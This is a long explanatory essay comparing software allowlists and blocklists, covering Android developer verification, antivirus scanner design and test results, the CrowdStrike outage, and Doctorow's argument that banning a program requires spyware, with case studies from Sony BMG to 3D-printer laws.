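Google insists that Android will stay open. In *Let's talk security*, it calls sideloading "fundamental to Android" and promises that verified developers can distribute apps however they like. Frey listed supporters of the plan, including Brazil's banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, but the ministries' endorsements will do little to reassure people worried about government influence.

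Registration also raises a concern about anonymity. Someone who writes an app for protesters may have good reason not to give Google a name that a government could later demand. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* says the company will handle government requests for information through the same legal process as before. But Google will now hold the names of developers who never used its store, so the same process could expose more people. Google suggests that developers who want to stay anonymous use a hobbyist account or rely on the advanced flow. A hobbyist account reaches at most 50 devices, and the advanced flow makes each user wait a day, so a protest app that relies on it will lose many users.

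F-Droid says that registration would end its project. It compiles apps from the public source code of volunteers, many of whom use pseudonyms, and usually signs them with its own key. Google's registry ties each app to its developer's identity and keys. In a post on F-Droid's forum, *Moving to distributing self-signed APKs*, the developer of an app called Orgro wrote that the app was registered with Google under a personal key, but F-Droid's copy had F-Droid's signature, so some users might soon be unable to install it. F-Droid can distribute the developer's signed copy instead if its own build of the source code produces a matching program. Not every developer can easily arrange that, and the Orgro developer, who worked on a Mac, was asking for help with it.

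Google has made some concessions. Its original announcement mentioned neither the advanced flow nor any way for ordinary owners to opt out, and it has since published a guide to registering apps that come from open-source repositories. Judging by the 99% figure, the campaign's call for developers to boycott registration has had little effect. In the summer of 2026, The Hacker News noted that Google had not yet explained how developers could appeal a mistaken decision or how long it would keep their personal details.

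### The November 2020 outage

Relying on a vendor's list can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to misuse it. Besides checking signatures and tickets, Macs contact Apple to check whether it has revoked a developer's certificate. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, the server that answered these requests had problems, and programs already installed on Macs around the world opened very slowly or not at all.

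MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020) reported that the trouble affected Macs connected to the internet. Offline Macs skipped the check and opened the program. Apple had designed the system to let programs run if the server was unreachable, but the system did not properly handle a server that was reachable but slow.

The outage drew attention to the requests. Jeffrey Paul, a security researcher, pointed out in an essay called "Your Computer Isn't Yours" that Macs sent them without encryption. Internet providers, and perhaps the US military, could read them. A request about a certificate identifies the developer, not the program, but many developers sell only one or two programs, so an observer could often guess which one somebody had opened, and when.

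Apple replied that it had never combined data from these checks with information about its users or their devices, and that the requests had never included the user's Apple ID. It stopped logging the internet addresses the requests came from and said it would delete those it had already collected. It also promised that within a year it would encrypt the requests, improve protection against server failures, and add a setting to let owners opt out.

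The Eclectic Light Company, which kept track of these promises, acknowledged in March 2022 that Apple had made some changes, but a year later it reported that the opt-out was still missing. Apple's current support page repeats its privacy assurances but does not offer an opt-out. Some owners had responded to the outage by blocking their Macs from contacting the server. That keeps the information private, but a Mac that cannot reach the server may go on trusting a certificate after Apple has revoked it.

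## The case for running everything except known bad programs

Someone who writes a program for a Windows or Linux computer can usually run it, post it on a website and give it to friends without opening an account, paying a fee or showing anyone an ID. Windows may warn people about an unfamiliar download, but in most cases they can run it anyway. An allowlist requires every developer to satisfy the list keeper, including the great majority whose programs are harmless, while a blocklist inconveniences people only after the list keeper finds something wrong with a program.

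Requiring approval matters most for programs with few users, such as a script for one office or a hobbyist's game. Their developers have little to gain from applying, and some will not bother. The list keeper hears complaints only about programs it refuses, so it doesn't learn about those that people decided not to write.

A blocklist is also easy to correct. If an antivirus company lists a harmless program by mistake, it deletes the entry, and the program works again on every customer's computer after the next update. If the company has missed some malware, it adds an entry, but this does not recover a stolen password or a destroyed file. The case for blocklisting therefore depends on how much malware runs before it is listed, and on how much of a burden the scanner is to its users.

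### How a scanner examines a program

A scanner usually runs when something happens to a file, such as a browser saving a download. The operating system notifies the scanner, which can stop other programs from opening the file until the scan finishes. The scanner applies several tests, starting with those that need the least computation.

The simplest test is to calculate the file's hash and look it up in a list of known malware. The scanner has to read the whole file, but the test is quick and a match is hardly ever wrong. It catches only exact copies, so attackers automatically produce altered versions. *Windows 11 client security*, from the German testing laboratory AV-TEST, reports that the laboratory added 35 million Windows samples to its malware database in the first half of 2024, or about 190,000 a day. Ranum's figure for 2005 was 200 to 700 new threats a month. The two counts are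 not directly comparable, since many of the 35 million are variants of the same malware.

To catch variants, scanners also look for byte patterns, pieces of code or text that recur throughout a family of malware. Many analysts write these patterns in YARA, an open-source rule language. A YARA rule might match any Windows program that contains at least two of three particular phrases. Meadowcroft, in *XProtect & YARA*, found that Apple writes some rules only as building blocks for others, including one that just recognises the Windows program format. An attacker can hide a pattern by compressing or encrypting the program, so the scanner may have to unpack the file or read the program's memory after it starts.

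Heuristics are rules of thumb, or machine-learning models, that estimate whether a file resembles malware. A scanner might flag an unsigned program that hides most of its code and requests the ability to record keystrokes. Heuristics can catch new malware, but many harmless programs have some of the same features.

If the scanner still can't classify a program, it can run it in a sandbox, an isolated, simulated computer, and record what the program tries to do. On the owner's machine, this test can last only a few seconds before the delay becomes annoying. If the scanner sends the vendor a copy, the vendor can run a longer test on its own servers. Some malware evades detection by checking for signs of a sandbox, or by waiting, and does nothing harmful until the test is over.

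The scanner can also let the program run normally and monitor its behaviour. A program that encrypts hundreds of documents in a minute is probably ransomware, whatever its code looks like. To detect such behaviour, the scanner must track which files each program opens, which other programs it starts and where it connects. Some damage may occur before the scanner detects the program, so some products also try to reverse the changes.

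At any stage the scanner can check a file's reputation with the vendor's cloud service by sending the file's hash, and sometimes the file itself. The service can take into account how common the file is and who signed it. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from an Austrian laboratory, gives two reasons for doing this. The vendor can classify a new file immediately, and malware authors cannot study detection rules that stay on the vendor's servers. In practice, a good blocklist scanner also uses an allowlist of known good files, held in the cloud, to correct its own mistakes. AV-Comparatives warns that false positives can increase when a computer is offline and cannot consult it.

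### Why scanners work inside the kernel

An ordinary program cannot see everything that other programs do, and malware with administrator rights could switch it off. Many security companies therefore put part of the scanner in a driver, which runs inside the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that a driver can watch the whole system and block a program or file before it does anything. A driver can also load early enough to detect bootkits, and it can handle heavy network traffic faster. It is harder to disable, even with administrator rights.

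Running software in a kernel driver makes the computer less reliable. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a fault in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer.

Microsoft has been trying to reduce this risk. Its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a system that would let antivirus products run outside the kernel, as other apps do. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the system's general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* says the change moves security products out of the kernel, but only the security companies' own code moves. In *WESP*, DbgMan (2026) took the system apart and found a Microsoft driver that still monitors programs, files and settings from inside the kernel. Security companies give the driver rules, and it can block whatever matches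 them. The new design should cause fewer crashes because fewer companies need to run code in the kernel, but the scanner can still see and block almost everything the owner does.

### Scanners built into Windows, macOS and Android

Windows comes with Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which uses local scanning and the cloud. Windows also has a separate blocklist for drivers. It requires drivers to be signed, but attackers can install a genuine signed driver with a known flaw and exploit the flaw to get into the kernel. The blocklist includes these drivers, along with malicious ones and certificates used to sign malware.

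Instead of blocklisting a driver, Microsoft could revoke the certificate of a company whose driver is flawed or whose key has leaked. Vumetric's *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender* (2022) quotes a warning that if Microsoft revoked a giant vendor's leaked certificate, "everyone's devices may stop working". A blocklist can block one bad driver without affecting the company's other drivers. Microsoft still recommends an allowlist of drivers where feasible, which is reasonable because a computer needs few drivers and each has great power over it. The argument for letting people run whatever they like is much stronger for ordinary programs.

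Apple's scanner for Macs, XProtect, checks files against YARA rules and lists of blocked software, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS* (2021). 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2024) reports that it does this when an app first launches, when the app changes and when Apple updates the rules. A second component scans for malware and removes it when the Mac is not busy. XProtect can therefore catch malware that Apple missed during notarization, once Apple has learned to recognise it.

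A third component uses rules to detect suspicious behaviour, such as a program opening files in sensitive locations. The Eclectic Light Company's *XProtect ascendant* (2024) lists 12 of these rules, up from 7. Apple uses what they reveal about unknown malware to improve its lists, but says it does not use them to block apps. The first Mac to report an attack therefore gets no protection from that report until Apple acts on it.

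On Android phones with Google's services, Google Play Protect scans apps from the Play store and elsewhere at installation and periodically afterwards. It can warn the owner, disable an app or remove it. Apps from registered developers still have to pass these checks.

### How well scanners do in tests

*The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) describes AV-TEST's trial of 14 home security products in March and April 2026. The laboratory exposed them to more than 12,000 malware samples, and eight products detected every one. Defender made one minor error. The three weakest products scored as low as 91.7% in parts of the test.

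AV-Comparatives tested 20 products in March 2026 against 10,000 samples. It scanned the samples offline, then online, and then ran any that the scans had not detected. A product failed on a sample if it did not prevent or reverse every change the malware made. The table shows selected results.

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped in the end | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
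| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft Defender | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| TotalAV | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, the products missed about 880 of the 10,000 samples when scanning offline and 320 when scanning online, but only 21 succeeded when run. Panda relied heavily on the cloud and on blocking malware as it ran, and it also raised the most false alarms. A scanner can always improve its detection rate by flagging more files, so the detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, and vice versa.

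### False alarms

AV-TEST also copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to each computer. Thirteen of the 14 products wrongly flagged at most two of them. An allowlist of 30 programs would have blocked nearly all the applications. This comparison unfairly favors the blocklist, because no owner wants 1.5 million applications, but it shows how rarely a good scanner interferes with established software.

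A product's false alarm count depends on which harmless files the laboratory chooses. Malwarebytes was among the 13 products with almost no false alarms at AV-TEST, but the same version had 23 at AV-Comparatives. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files, so no test can establish the true rate of false alarms. Fifteen of the names Malwarebytes gave its 23 detections refer to heuristics, machine learning, AI or a sandbox, which suggests that most of the errors came from the methods scanners use to detect malware that isn't on a known list.

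Mistakes also tend to spread from one product to another. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged the same harmless package, Thinkgrinder. Ten of the 20 share three scanning engines, and AV-Comparatives complains that some vendors assume a file must be malware because other vendors detect it. Some vendors also excuse a false alarm by saying that the software was too new and had not yet been added to their list of good programs. The laboratory is right to reject this excuse, because a scanner that blocks programs for being new is applying default deny. The developer of an obscure program may then have to ask a dozen antivirus companies for approval instead of only Apple.

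### Malware that nobody has listed

High scores in these tests are weak evidence of how well products protect against malware that has only just appeared. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, so vendors had time to find the same samples. It chose recent, widespread malware and removed some of the samples that every product detected, to keep the test demanding. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), which used live malicious web addresses, cautions that a score of 100% applies only to the widespread samples in the test.

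AV-TEST includes some brand-new malware, which is a harder trial. But a laboratory can test only malware that somebody has already found, and an attacker who writes a program for one victim will try to keep it out of everyone's collection. SE Labs (2026) imitated targeted attacks as well as common ones. Its July report on 11 home products found that they were generally effective against common threats, but that targeted attacks caused problems for most of them. This agrees with what Sedgewick and colleagues observed in 2015, and it is the strongest evidence in favour of an allowlist. (Why no scanner can recognise every harmful program is a separate question, about the limits of computation.)

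The delay before a new threat is listed varies greatly. A cloud service can block a file on every connected computer soon after the vendor identifies it. Apple updated XProtect's rules every two weeks for much of 2024 and then once a month. Microsoft usually updates its driver blocklist only once or twice a year, with each major release of Windows, although owners can install newer versions of the list themselves. Until October 2022, a fault in Microsoft's update process left older versions of Windows with an older list.

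Some of the delay is deliberate. Blocking a driver can stop a device from working or crash the computer, so Microsoft leaves some known vulnerable drivers off the standard list while their makers get customers to install repaired versions. Attackers can use those drivers in the meantime.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Vendors can shorten the delay by sending new detection rules quickly, but a bad rule then spreads just as fast. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its scanner for organisations. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

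CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of rule to Falcon to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The new type's definition listed 21 pieces of information for a rule to examine, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the rules used in testing and the first ones sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it.

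One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a particular value for the 21st item in a list. When Falcon tried to read that item, it went past the end of the list into memory it should not have touched, and crashed. Because Falcon was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. CrowdStrike's tool for checking rules before release also assumed that there would be 21 items.

The update disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines estimated its losses from cancelled flights at more than $500 million. Ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

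Any kernel software can crash a computer, including software that enforces an allowlist, so the outage is not an argument against blocklists alone. But a scanner needs new rules far more often than new code, and vendors are under pressure to release those rules immediately. Microsoft's certification process tests each new version of Falcon with the rules available at the time, and CrowdStrike can send out more rules afterwards without repeating the process. CrowdStrike calls these rules configuration data rather than code, but they still crashed the machines.

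CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages. It now sends new rules to small groups of computers first and lets customers decide when to receive them. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. The last computers to receive a rule are protected later, but the delay seems worthwhile. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

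### Whether owners consent

People would be alarmed if a stranger installed a scanner that read every file, watched every program and reported to a company. The usual reply is that owners want the protection and can remove the scanner if they change their minds, and much of this is true. People have paid for antivirus software for decades, they can choose among many products, and Microsoft says customers can replace or supplement the security that comes with Windows.

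Built-in scanners are harder to remove. Android owners can turn off Play Protect, but a Mac's settings have no switch for XProtect. Windows owners can turn off Defender's continuous scanning, but it comes back on after a while unless they have installed another antivirus product. They can also turn off the driver blocklist, but according to Microsoft Learn, the switch is greyed out while certain other protections are active. One of these, memory integrity, is on by default on most new Windows 11 computers, so the owner has to find it and turn it off first.

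These obstacles exist because someone who has stolen an administrator's password can give the computer the same commands as its owner. If those commands could always shut down the scanner, it would be little use against a serious attacker. But the obstacles also make it harder for the owner to shut the scanner down.

Most people never chose the scanner that came with their computer and have little idea what it reads or sends. Refusing to share information with the vendor can also reduce their protection, as the gap between the offline and online results shows. Employees usually have no say over the scanner on a work computer, and the passengers whose flights Delta cancelled had not agreed to the airline's use of one either.

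The owner's consent is still a good defence of scanners on personal computers, because the owner and the scanner's maker both want to keep malware out. The owner therefore has no reason to hide files from the scanner or tamper with it. That changes if the owner wants to run the forbidden program, which is the situation Doctorow had in mind when he argued that a ban requires spyware.

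## The argument that banning a program requires spyware

Doctorow's 2011 talk started with copyright. Record companies wanted computers that would play a song but not copy it, and Doctorow expected other industries and governments to make similar demands. He mentioned software that could switch a radio to air traffic control frequencies or let a 3D printer make gun parts or drugs. He admitted some of these programs would alarm him too, but he thought nobody could ban them without making computers work against their owners.

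His argument has four steps:

1. Every general-purpose computer can run every program.
2. No known design removes one program and keeps all the others.
3. A ban therefore needs a second program, which watches for the banned one and stops it.
4. The owner may want to run the banned program, so the second program has to be hidden from the owner or impossible to stop.

Doctorow concluded that the closest anyone can come to a computer without the banned program is "a computer with spyware".

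He thought lawmakers missed this because they were used to machines like cars. A car without a hands-free phone is still a car, so banning hands-free phones makes sense. Nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to bank robbers, because a wheel has no separate part that serves only robbers. A computer is more like a wheel in this respect, although it looks like a car, with many features that a law could remove one at a time.

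### Why no processor leaves out one program

The first two steps are sound, with some qualifications. A real computer has limited memory and speed, so some programs are too big for it to run. Within those limits, all programs use the same small set of operations, such as adding, comparing and copying numbers. A designer who removed the operations that a banned program needs would disable most other programs too. The ban might still fail, because software can imitate a missing operation. For example, a processor with no circuit for multiplication can multiply by adding repeatedly.

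A computer can easily refuse a particular file by checking its hash. But people who want to ban a program care about what it does, and countless different files can do the same thing. There are proven limits on how well any scanner can recognise them all.

The talk's abstract, reprinted in the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012), says only that there is "no known" computer of the kind regulators want. This is a claim about engineering that a new design could in principle refute, but nobody has produced one since. Doctorow put it more bluntly in *The internet was made for privacy* (2025), writing that there is no such thing as "Turing-complete minus one", where "Turing-complete" means able to run any program.

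Designers can, however, rule out a whole category of activity by leaving out hardware. A computer with no network adapter cannot go online, whatever software it runs, so it needs no scanner to enforce the restriction. This method is too crude to ban a single program, because it also blocks every harmless program that needs the network.

### Locked devices

The step from "no such design exists" to "a ban needs a program that watches" is weaker. A ban can be a law with penalties for breaking it. In California it is already a crime to help someone make a gun illegally with a 3D printer, and police can investigate that without any software on the printer. Doctorow would answer that such laws do not prevent anything. A 1996 copyright treaty led countries to outlaw tools for breaking copy protection, and copying kept getting easier. But governments keep many laws that some people break, so a ban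 needs technical enforcement only if it has to stop nearly everyone.

Even then, a device can block the banned program without watching for it. An iPhone blocks everything that Apple has not approved, so it needs no description of the program. Doctorow knew about locked devices, and said that appliance makers use "some combination of rootkits, spyware, and code-signing" to control what owners run. (A rootkit is software that hides itself, or other software, from the operating system's usual tools.) He then called the result a computer with spyware on it, as if the three methods were the same.

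Code signing is different from the other two because it can restrict a phone's owner without spying on them. A phone can check a signature without reading the owner's documents, recording what they do or reporting to anybody. Some vendors add online checks that reveal more, as Apple did on Macs, but a phone doesn't need them to refuse an unsigned program.

A locked phone also does not depend on secrecy. In the 2012 talk, Doctorow argued that digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying, is effective only while its workings stay secret. That fairly describes a film player, which has to contain the key that unlocks the film, so an owner who finds the key can copy the film. A phone that checks signatures contains no such secret, because the signing key stays with the vendor. Attackers instead have to find a flaw in the phone's software, which they often do.

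Doctorow now writes, in the 2025 essay, that nobody can make a computer that runs only authorised programs, and that governments can only make it a crime to modify a locked device. *The battle for Ring Zero* (2022) gives his reason. It distinguishes a computer that cannot run a program from one that can but is set up not to. Every locked device is the second kind, because its processor could run the program if someone got past the checks. He points out that attackers had found flaws in eight years' worth of the iPhone's security hardware, and that Apple could not repair them.

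Locks have these flaws, but most iPhone owners still run only what Apple allows. Doctorow quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, who said that using locks to keep honest users honest is "like keeping tall users tall". The comparison leaves out people who would install a banned app if it took one tap but would not spend a weekend breaking into their phone. A locked device could be enough for a government that wants to make a program rare and does not mind if a few experts run it.

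So the argument doesn't apply to a locked device, but only because the device no longer runs every program. To stop one program, the list keeper has to refuse every program it has not approved, including harmless ones people write for themselves. Anyone who wants to ban one program and allow all others still has to use a scanner.

### Hidden scanners and scanners that cannot be stopped

Hiding a scanner is very different for the computer's owner from making it impossible to stop, although in the last step of the argument they count as two ways to do the same job. People can buy another computer, complain to a politician or ask researchers to examine the scanner only if they know about it. Doctorow mentions a school district near Philadelphia that gave pupils laptops with software for secretly operating the camera. The district photographed them thousands of times at home, and got into serious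 trouble only after people found out.

Disclosure is less useful if the law requires the same scanner on every computer, because buyers then can't choose a computer without it. But even a compulsory scanner could block the banned program without recording or reporting the attempt. "Spyware" usually suggests software that is secret and sends information to someone else. Doctorow's argument proves that the owner must be unable to turn the scanner off, but not that the scanner must do either of those things.

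Hiding a scanner is mainly useful to companies that cannot stop the owner from removing it. A company that controls the operating system can announce its scanner and prevent its removal, but one that only supplies a program for somebody else's operating system may have no better option than to hide the scanner and hope the owner never notices.

### Why an imposed scanner needs an allowlist

Suppose a government requires every PC to have a scanner that blocks one program, and an owner with administrator rights wants to run that program. The owner could:

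- stop the scanner or delete it
- load a driver into the kernel that gives the scanner false information
- start the computer with a different operating system that has no scanner
- replace the start-up software that loads the scanner.

The operating system can refuse the owner's command to delete the scanner. To stop the owner from getting around it in other ways, the computer has to refuse to run certain drivers, operating systems and start-up software. A blocklist of these would not work for long, since the owner could write a new driver or alter an old one until it no longer matched the list. A second scanner that looked for suspicious drivers would have the same weaknesses as the first. The computer therefore has to refuse all low-level software except what the list keeper has approved.

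The PC could still run any ordinary application that was not on the blocklist, but the blocklist would depend on an allowlist of low-level software. It would fail whenever someone got unapproved code past that allowlist. Most Windows PCs already have much of what is needed, because Secure Boot and driver-signing rules restrict low-level software. But their owners can turn Secure Boot off or install their own keys. A ban would have to take away that choice, so people who build their own version of Linux would need permission to start it, even if they had no interest in the banned program.

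Makers of computer games are in much the same position as a government enforcing a ban, because players who cheat want to run programs that the maker forbids. Doctorow noted in 2022 that cheats and the scanners that look for them had both moved into the kernel. Riot Games' scanner, Vanguard, now requires players on Windows 11 to have a TPM and turn on Secure Boot. Riot tells players about this, and anyone who objects can stop playing and remove the scanner.

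An allowlist is unnecessary if the ban only has to stop people who will not go to much trouble to evade it. A government could also punish owners who remove the scanner, or an inspector could look for the banned computation from outside the machine, for example by measuring its power use.

### Five attempts to impose a scanner

Companies and governments have tried to put scanners on other people's machines. Most looked for forbidden files rather than forbidden programs, but their makers also had to deal with owners who did not want the scanners.

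| Scanner | Did owners know about it? | Could they remove or avoid it? | Does it support Doctorow's argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy protection on Sony BMG's CDs, 2005 | No | Not without expert help | Yes |
| Green Dam, a web filter in China, 2009 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple's plan to scan photos, 2021 | Yes | Yes, by not using iCloud Photos | Only in part |
| North Korea's computers and tablets | In part | No, unless they broke the protection | Yes, though the tablets also have an allowlist |
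| Gun-blocking software for 3D printers, 2026 | Yes | The rules are not yet written | Too early to tell |

### Sony BMG's CDs

In October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found a rootkit on his own computer and traced it to a music CD from the record company Sony BMG. The disc had installed copy-protection software called XCP, which stopped Windows from listing any file or running program whose name began with a particular five-character prefix. When Russinovich deleted its drivers, his CD drive stopped working. Users accepted a licence before the installation, but the licence did not mention the rootkit.

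XCP included a blocklist. J. Alex Halderman and Ed Felten (2006), in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, found that the installer looked for about 200 known copying programs. If one was running, the installer told the owner to close it and ejected the disc if the program was still running after 30 seconds.

Doctorow said in 2011 that Sony had put the rootkit on 6 million CDs. That figure seems too high. Sony BMG told reporters in November 2005 that it had shipped about 4.7 million discs with XCP, and that customers had bought about 2.1 million of them. Many millions of other Sony BMG discs had a different copy-protection program, MediaMax, which had other problems but did not include the rootkit.

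The Sony BMG rootkit is Doctorow's best example. Sony BMG could not stop owners from removing its software from their computers, so it hid the software from them. The rootkit also made the computers less safe, because it hid any file whose name began with a certain prefix, and anyone could use that prefix. Within weeks, malware writers were using it, and so were people who wanted to hide cheats from the scanner in *World of Warcraft*.

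The failure also shows why an imposed scanner needs an allowlist. Windows at the time let an administrator load almost any driver, which is how XCP got into the kernel. Owners could do the same, so Russinovich could run a tool that found what the rootkit was hiding, and security companies could write software to remove it. Sony BMG recalled the discs about two weeks after he published his findings.

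### Green Dam

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered computer makers to supply a filter called Green Dam with every PC sold in the country from 1 July. The government presented it as a way to protect children from pornography. Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan examined the filter in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009). Green Dam checked web addresses against a blocklist, looked for large areas of skin colour in pictures, and searched text for forbidden phrases. Many of the phrases were political, including references to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. If someone typed one, Green Dam could close the program they were using.

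The Michigan team took less than a day to find flaws in Green Dam that would let any website a user visited take control of the computer. This supports the warning in Doctorow's 2012 talk that software designed to overrule the owner becomes dangerous if an attacker takes it over. But Green Dam does not support his claim that such software must be hidden or impossible to stop. The government had announced it, and anyone with its administrator password could uninstall it. The uninstaller worked when the researchers tested it, though it left behind some records of the user's activity.

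Green Dam was so easy to remove that it could not have enforced much against adults who owned their computers. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, after complaints in China and from foreign governments and companies. In August the ministry said home users could choose whether to install the filter, although schools and internet cafés would still have it.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

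In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. For each photo, the phone would calculate a fingerprint designed to stay the same if someone resized the picture, and compare it with a list from child-protection organisations. Searching a person's own device in this way is called client-side scanning. If about 30 photos matched, Apple's staff could look at copies of them and decide whether to report the account.

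Apple said what it planned to do, and owners could have avoided the scan by turning off iCloud Photos. But they could not have read the list, and Apple designed the phone not to reveal which photos had matched. Apple could be open about the scanner because iPhones run only Apple's operating system, so few owners would have been able to remove it. The plan therefore supports the claim that an imposed scanner depends on an allowlist, but counts against the claim that such a scanner has to be secret.

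*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and eleven other computer scientists, criticised the idea. It argued that people who share illegal images could alter them to avoid a match, while others could deliberately create harmless pictures that matched. Outside researchers had made such false matches within two weeks of Apple's announcement. The paper's main objection was that a government could get other material, such as political images, added to the list, and device owners would have no way to tell. Apple said it would refuse such requests. It delayed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

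The risk the paper describes applies to any scanner whose list somebody else can change. It is more serious when the scanner searches private files than when it checks only programs, because people's photos and messages reveal much more about them.

### North Korea's computers and tablets

The German security researchers Florian Grunow and Niklas Schiess took apart Red Star OS, North Korea's version of Linux, and presented their findings in December 2015. When someone opens a document, picture or video, even from a USB stick, Red Star can add a hidden mark to the file that identifies the computer. If the file passes through several machines, officials can work out who had it. Red Star also has a scanner that resembles antivirus software and can delete files that match a list of patterns. The system checks its own main files too, and if the owner has altered them, the computer can restart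 over and over.

A year later Grunow, Schiess and Manuel Lubetzki described a North Korean tablet called Woolim. It opens only files signed by the government or by the tablet itself, so people can view photos they took but not a film that a friend brought from abroad. The tablet allows only apps on an approved list, and it has no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It also takes screenshots as people use it, which owners can view in an app but cannot delete.

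Red Star closely matches Doctorow's description, with hidden monitoring and protection against the owner. The tablet is harder to fit into his argument because its allowlist doesn't depend on the screenshots to block unapproved apps and files. The government seems to have added the screenshots to find out what people do with approved software, and perhaps to frighten users, who can see that the tablet is keeping a record.

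A locked device can enforce a ban without spyware, but it makes spyware much easier to impose because the owner cannot install unapproved software to remove the screenshots. This is the best reason to share Doctorow's dislike of locked devices, even though he does not prove that they spy.

Even North Korea's controls on state-approved phones are imperfect. *Project Reveal* (2022), by Martyn Williams and Niklas Schiess, reports on people who got around them before leaving the country.

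### Gun-blocking software for 3D printers

Doctorow's prediction about 3D printers is now coming true. In 2026 New York became the first US state to pass a law that could require 3D printers to block the printing of guns (Lieb, 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody knows how many came from 3D printers. While the bill was still under discussion, the security expert Bruce Schneier applied Doctorow's argument to it in *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026). He sympathised with the aim but wrote that the plan "just won't work", for the same reason that DRM doesn't.

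California passed a similar law in September. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), defines blocking technology as something that keeps a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has determined that the file would not produce a gun or a part that turns a pistol into a machine gun. The system is still a blocklist because each file has to pass a scan but doesn't need anyone's approval in advance.

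The bill's history shows how a scanner leads to further controls. A printer's owner can avoid the scanner by replacing the printer's firmware, its built-in software, with a version that lacks it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has worked with Doctorow for many years, reported in April that the bill would make it a crime for owners to disable the scanner. In EFF's view, this amounted to a ban on third-party firmware. But the crime applied only to people who intended to make guns, according to the California Senate's analysis. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reports that another part of the bill would have allowed shops to sell only printers on a state list.

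The final law includes neither the crime nor the list. An amendment had also lowered the standard for the algorithm, which at first had to stop "a technically skilled user". EFF reported that under the new wording, the algorithm only had to make foreseeable attempts at evasion much less likely. Lawmakers had discovered that they could not stop skilled owners without controlling all the software on a printer, and they were not willing to do that.

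They may never have to decide how far to go. Morales (2026) points out in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that the law exempts existing printers and depends on a standard that nobody has written. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's justice department must check every three months whether ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard that proves the technology is feasible. If the department finds one in July 2027 and takes the full 24 months allowed to write its rules, the ban on selling printers that don't comply will start in mid-2030. If there is still no standard in July 2029, the department can stop checking.

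Moms Demand Action, which supports California's law, says in *California Assembly Passes Landmark Bill* (2026) that the scanning uses "existing technology" and will not interfere with legitimate printing. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, describes New York's law as a mandate for "surveillance and censorship". "Censorship" is easier to justify than "surveillance". California's law does not require a printer to send files to anyone, and a printer with enough computing power could scan them itself. But manufacturers may prefer to scan files on their own servers, where the scanner is easier to update, and they would then receive a copy of every design.

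Readers of Schneier's blog raised a precedent that seems to count against Doctorow. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, and neither will the image editor Photoshop, yet few people would call this spyware. Copiers can do this because central banks print a pattern on banknotes for machines to detect, and the number of currencies is limited. Nobody puts such a mark on the design for an illegal gun. One reader also noted that open-source image editors do not have the check, so people can use those to edit a picture of a banknote. The check discourages casual forgers and rarely affects anyone else, which is probably as much as a scanner can achieve on machines that their owners control.

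### Lockdown, certainty and aircraft

Doctorow's views on the underlying hardware have changed twice. EFF objected to early plans for security chips in PCs because the chips would let other people enforce rules against the owner. In October 2003, EFF proposed letting the owner make the chip give a false report about the computer's software, so that a website or film company could not use the report to punish people for their choice of program (EFF 2003). This change would keep the chip's security benefits and leave the owner in control.

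By 2012 Doctorow had come to support the chips, as the Long Now Foundation's summary of another version of his talk confirms (*The Coming Century of War Against Your Computer*, 2012). He wanted them used for "certainty", where the owner chooses the trusted keys, rather than "lockdown", where someone else does. He compared the chip to the one fact Descartes could not doubt, because owners could start from its reports to find out whether spyware was present. In his view, Android phones at the time offered freedom without certainty, because owners could install anything but could not verify the start-up software.

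Under certainty, the owner controls the keys, so the computer can't enforce a government ban on a program because the owner can approve it anyway. Under lockdown, someone else controls the keys and the computer can enforce the ban, but the owner has to trust the key holder with much more than that one program.

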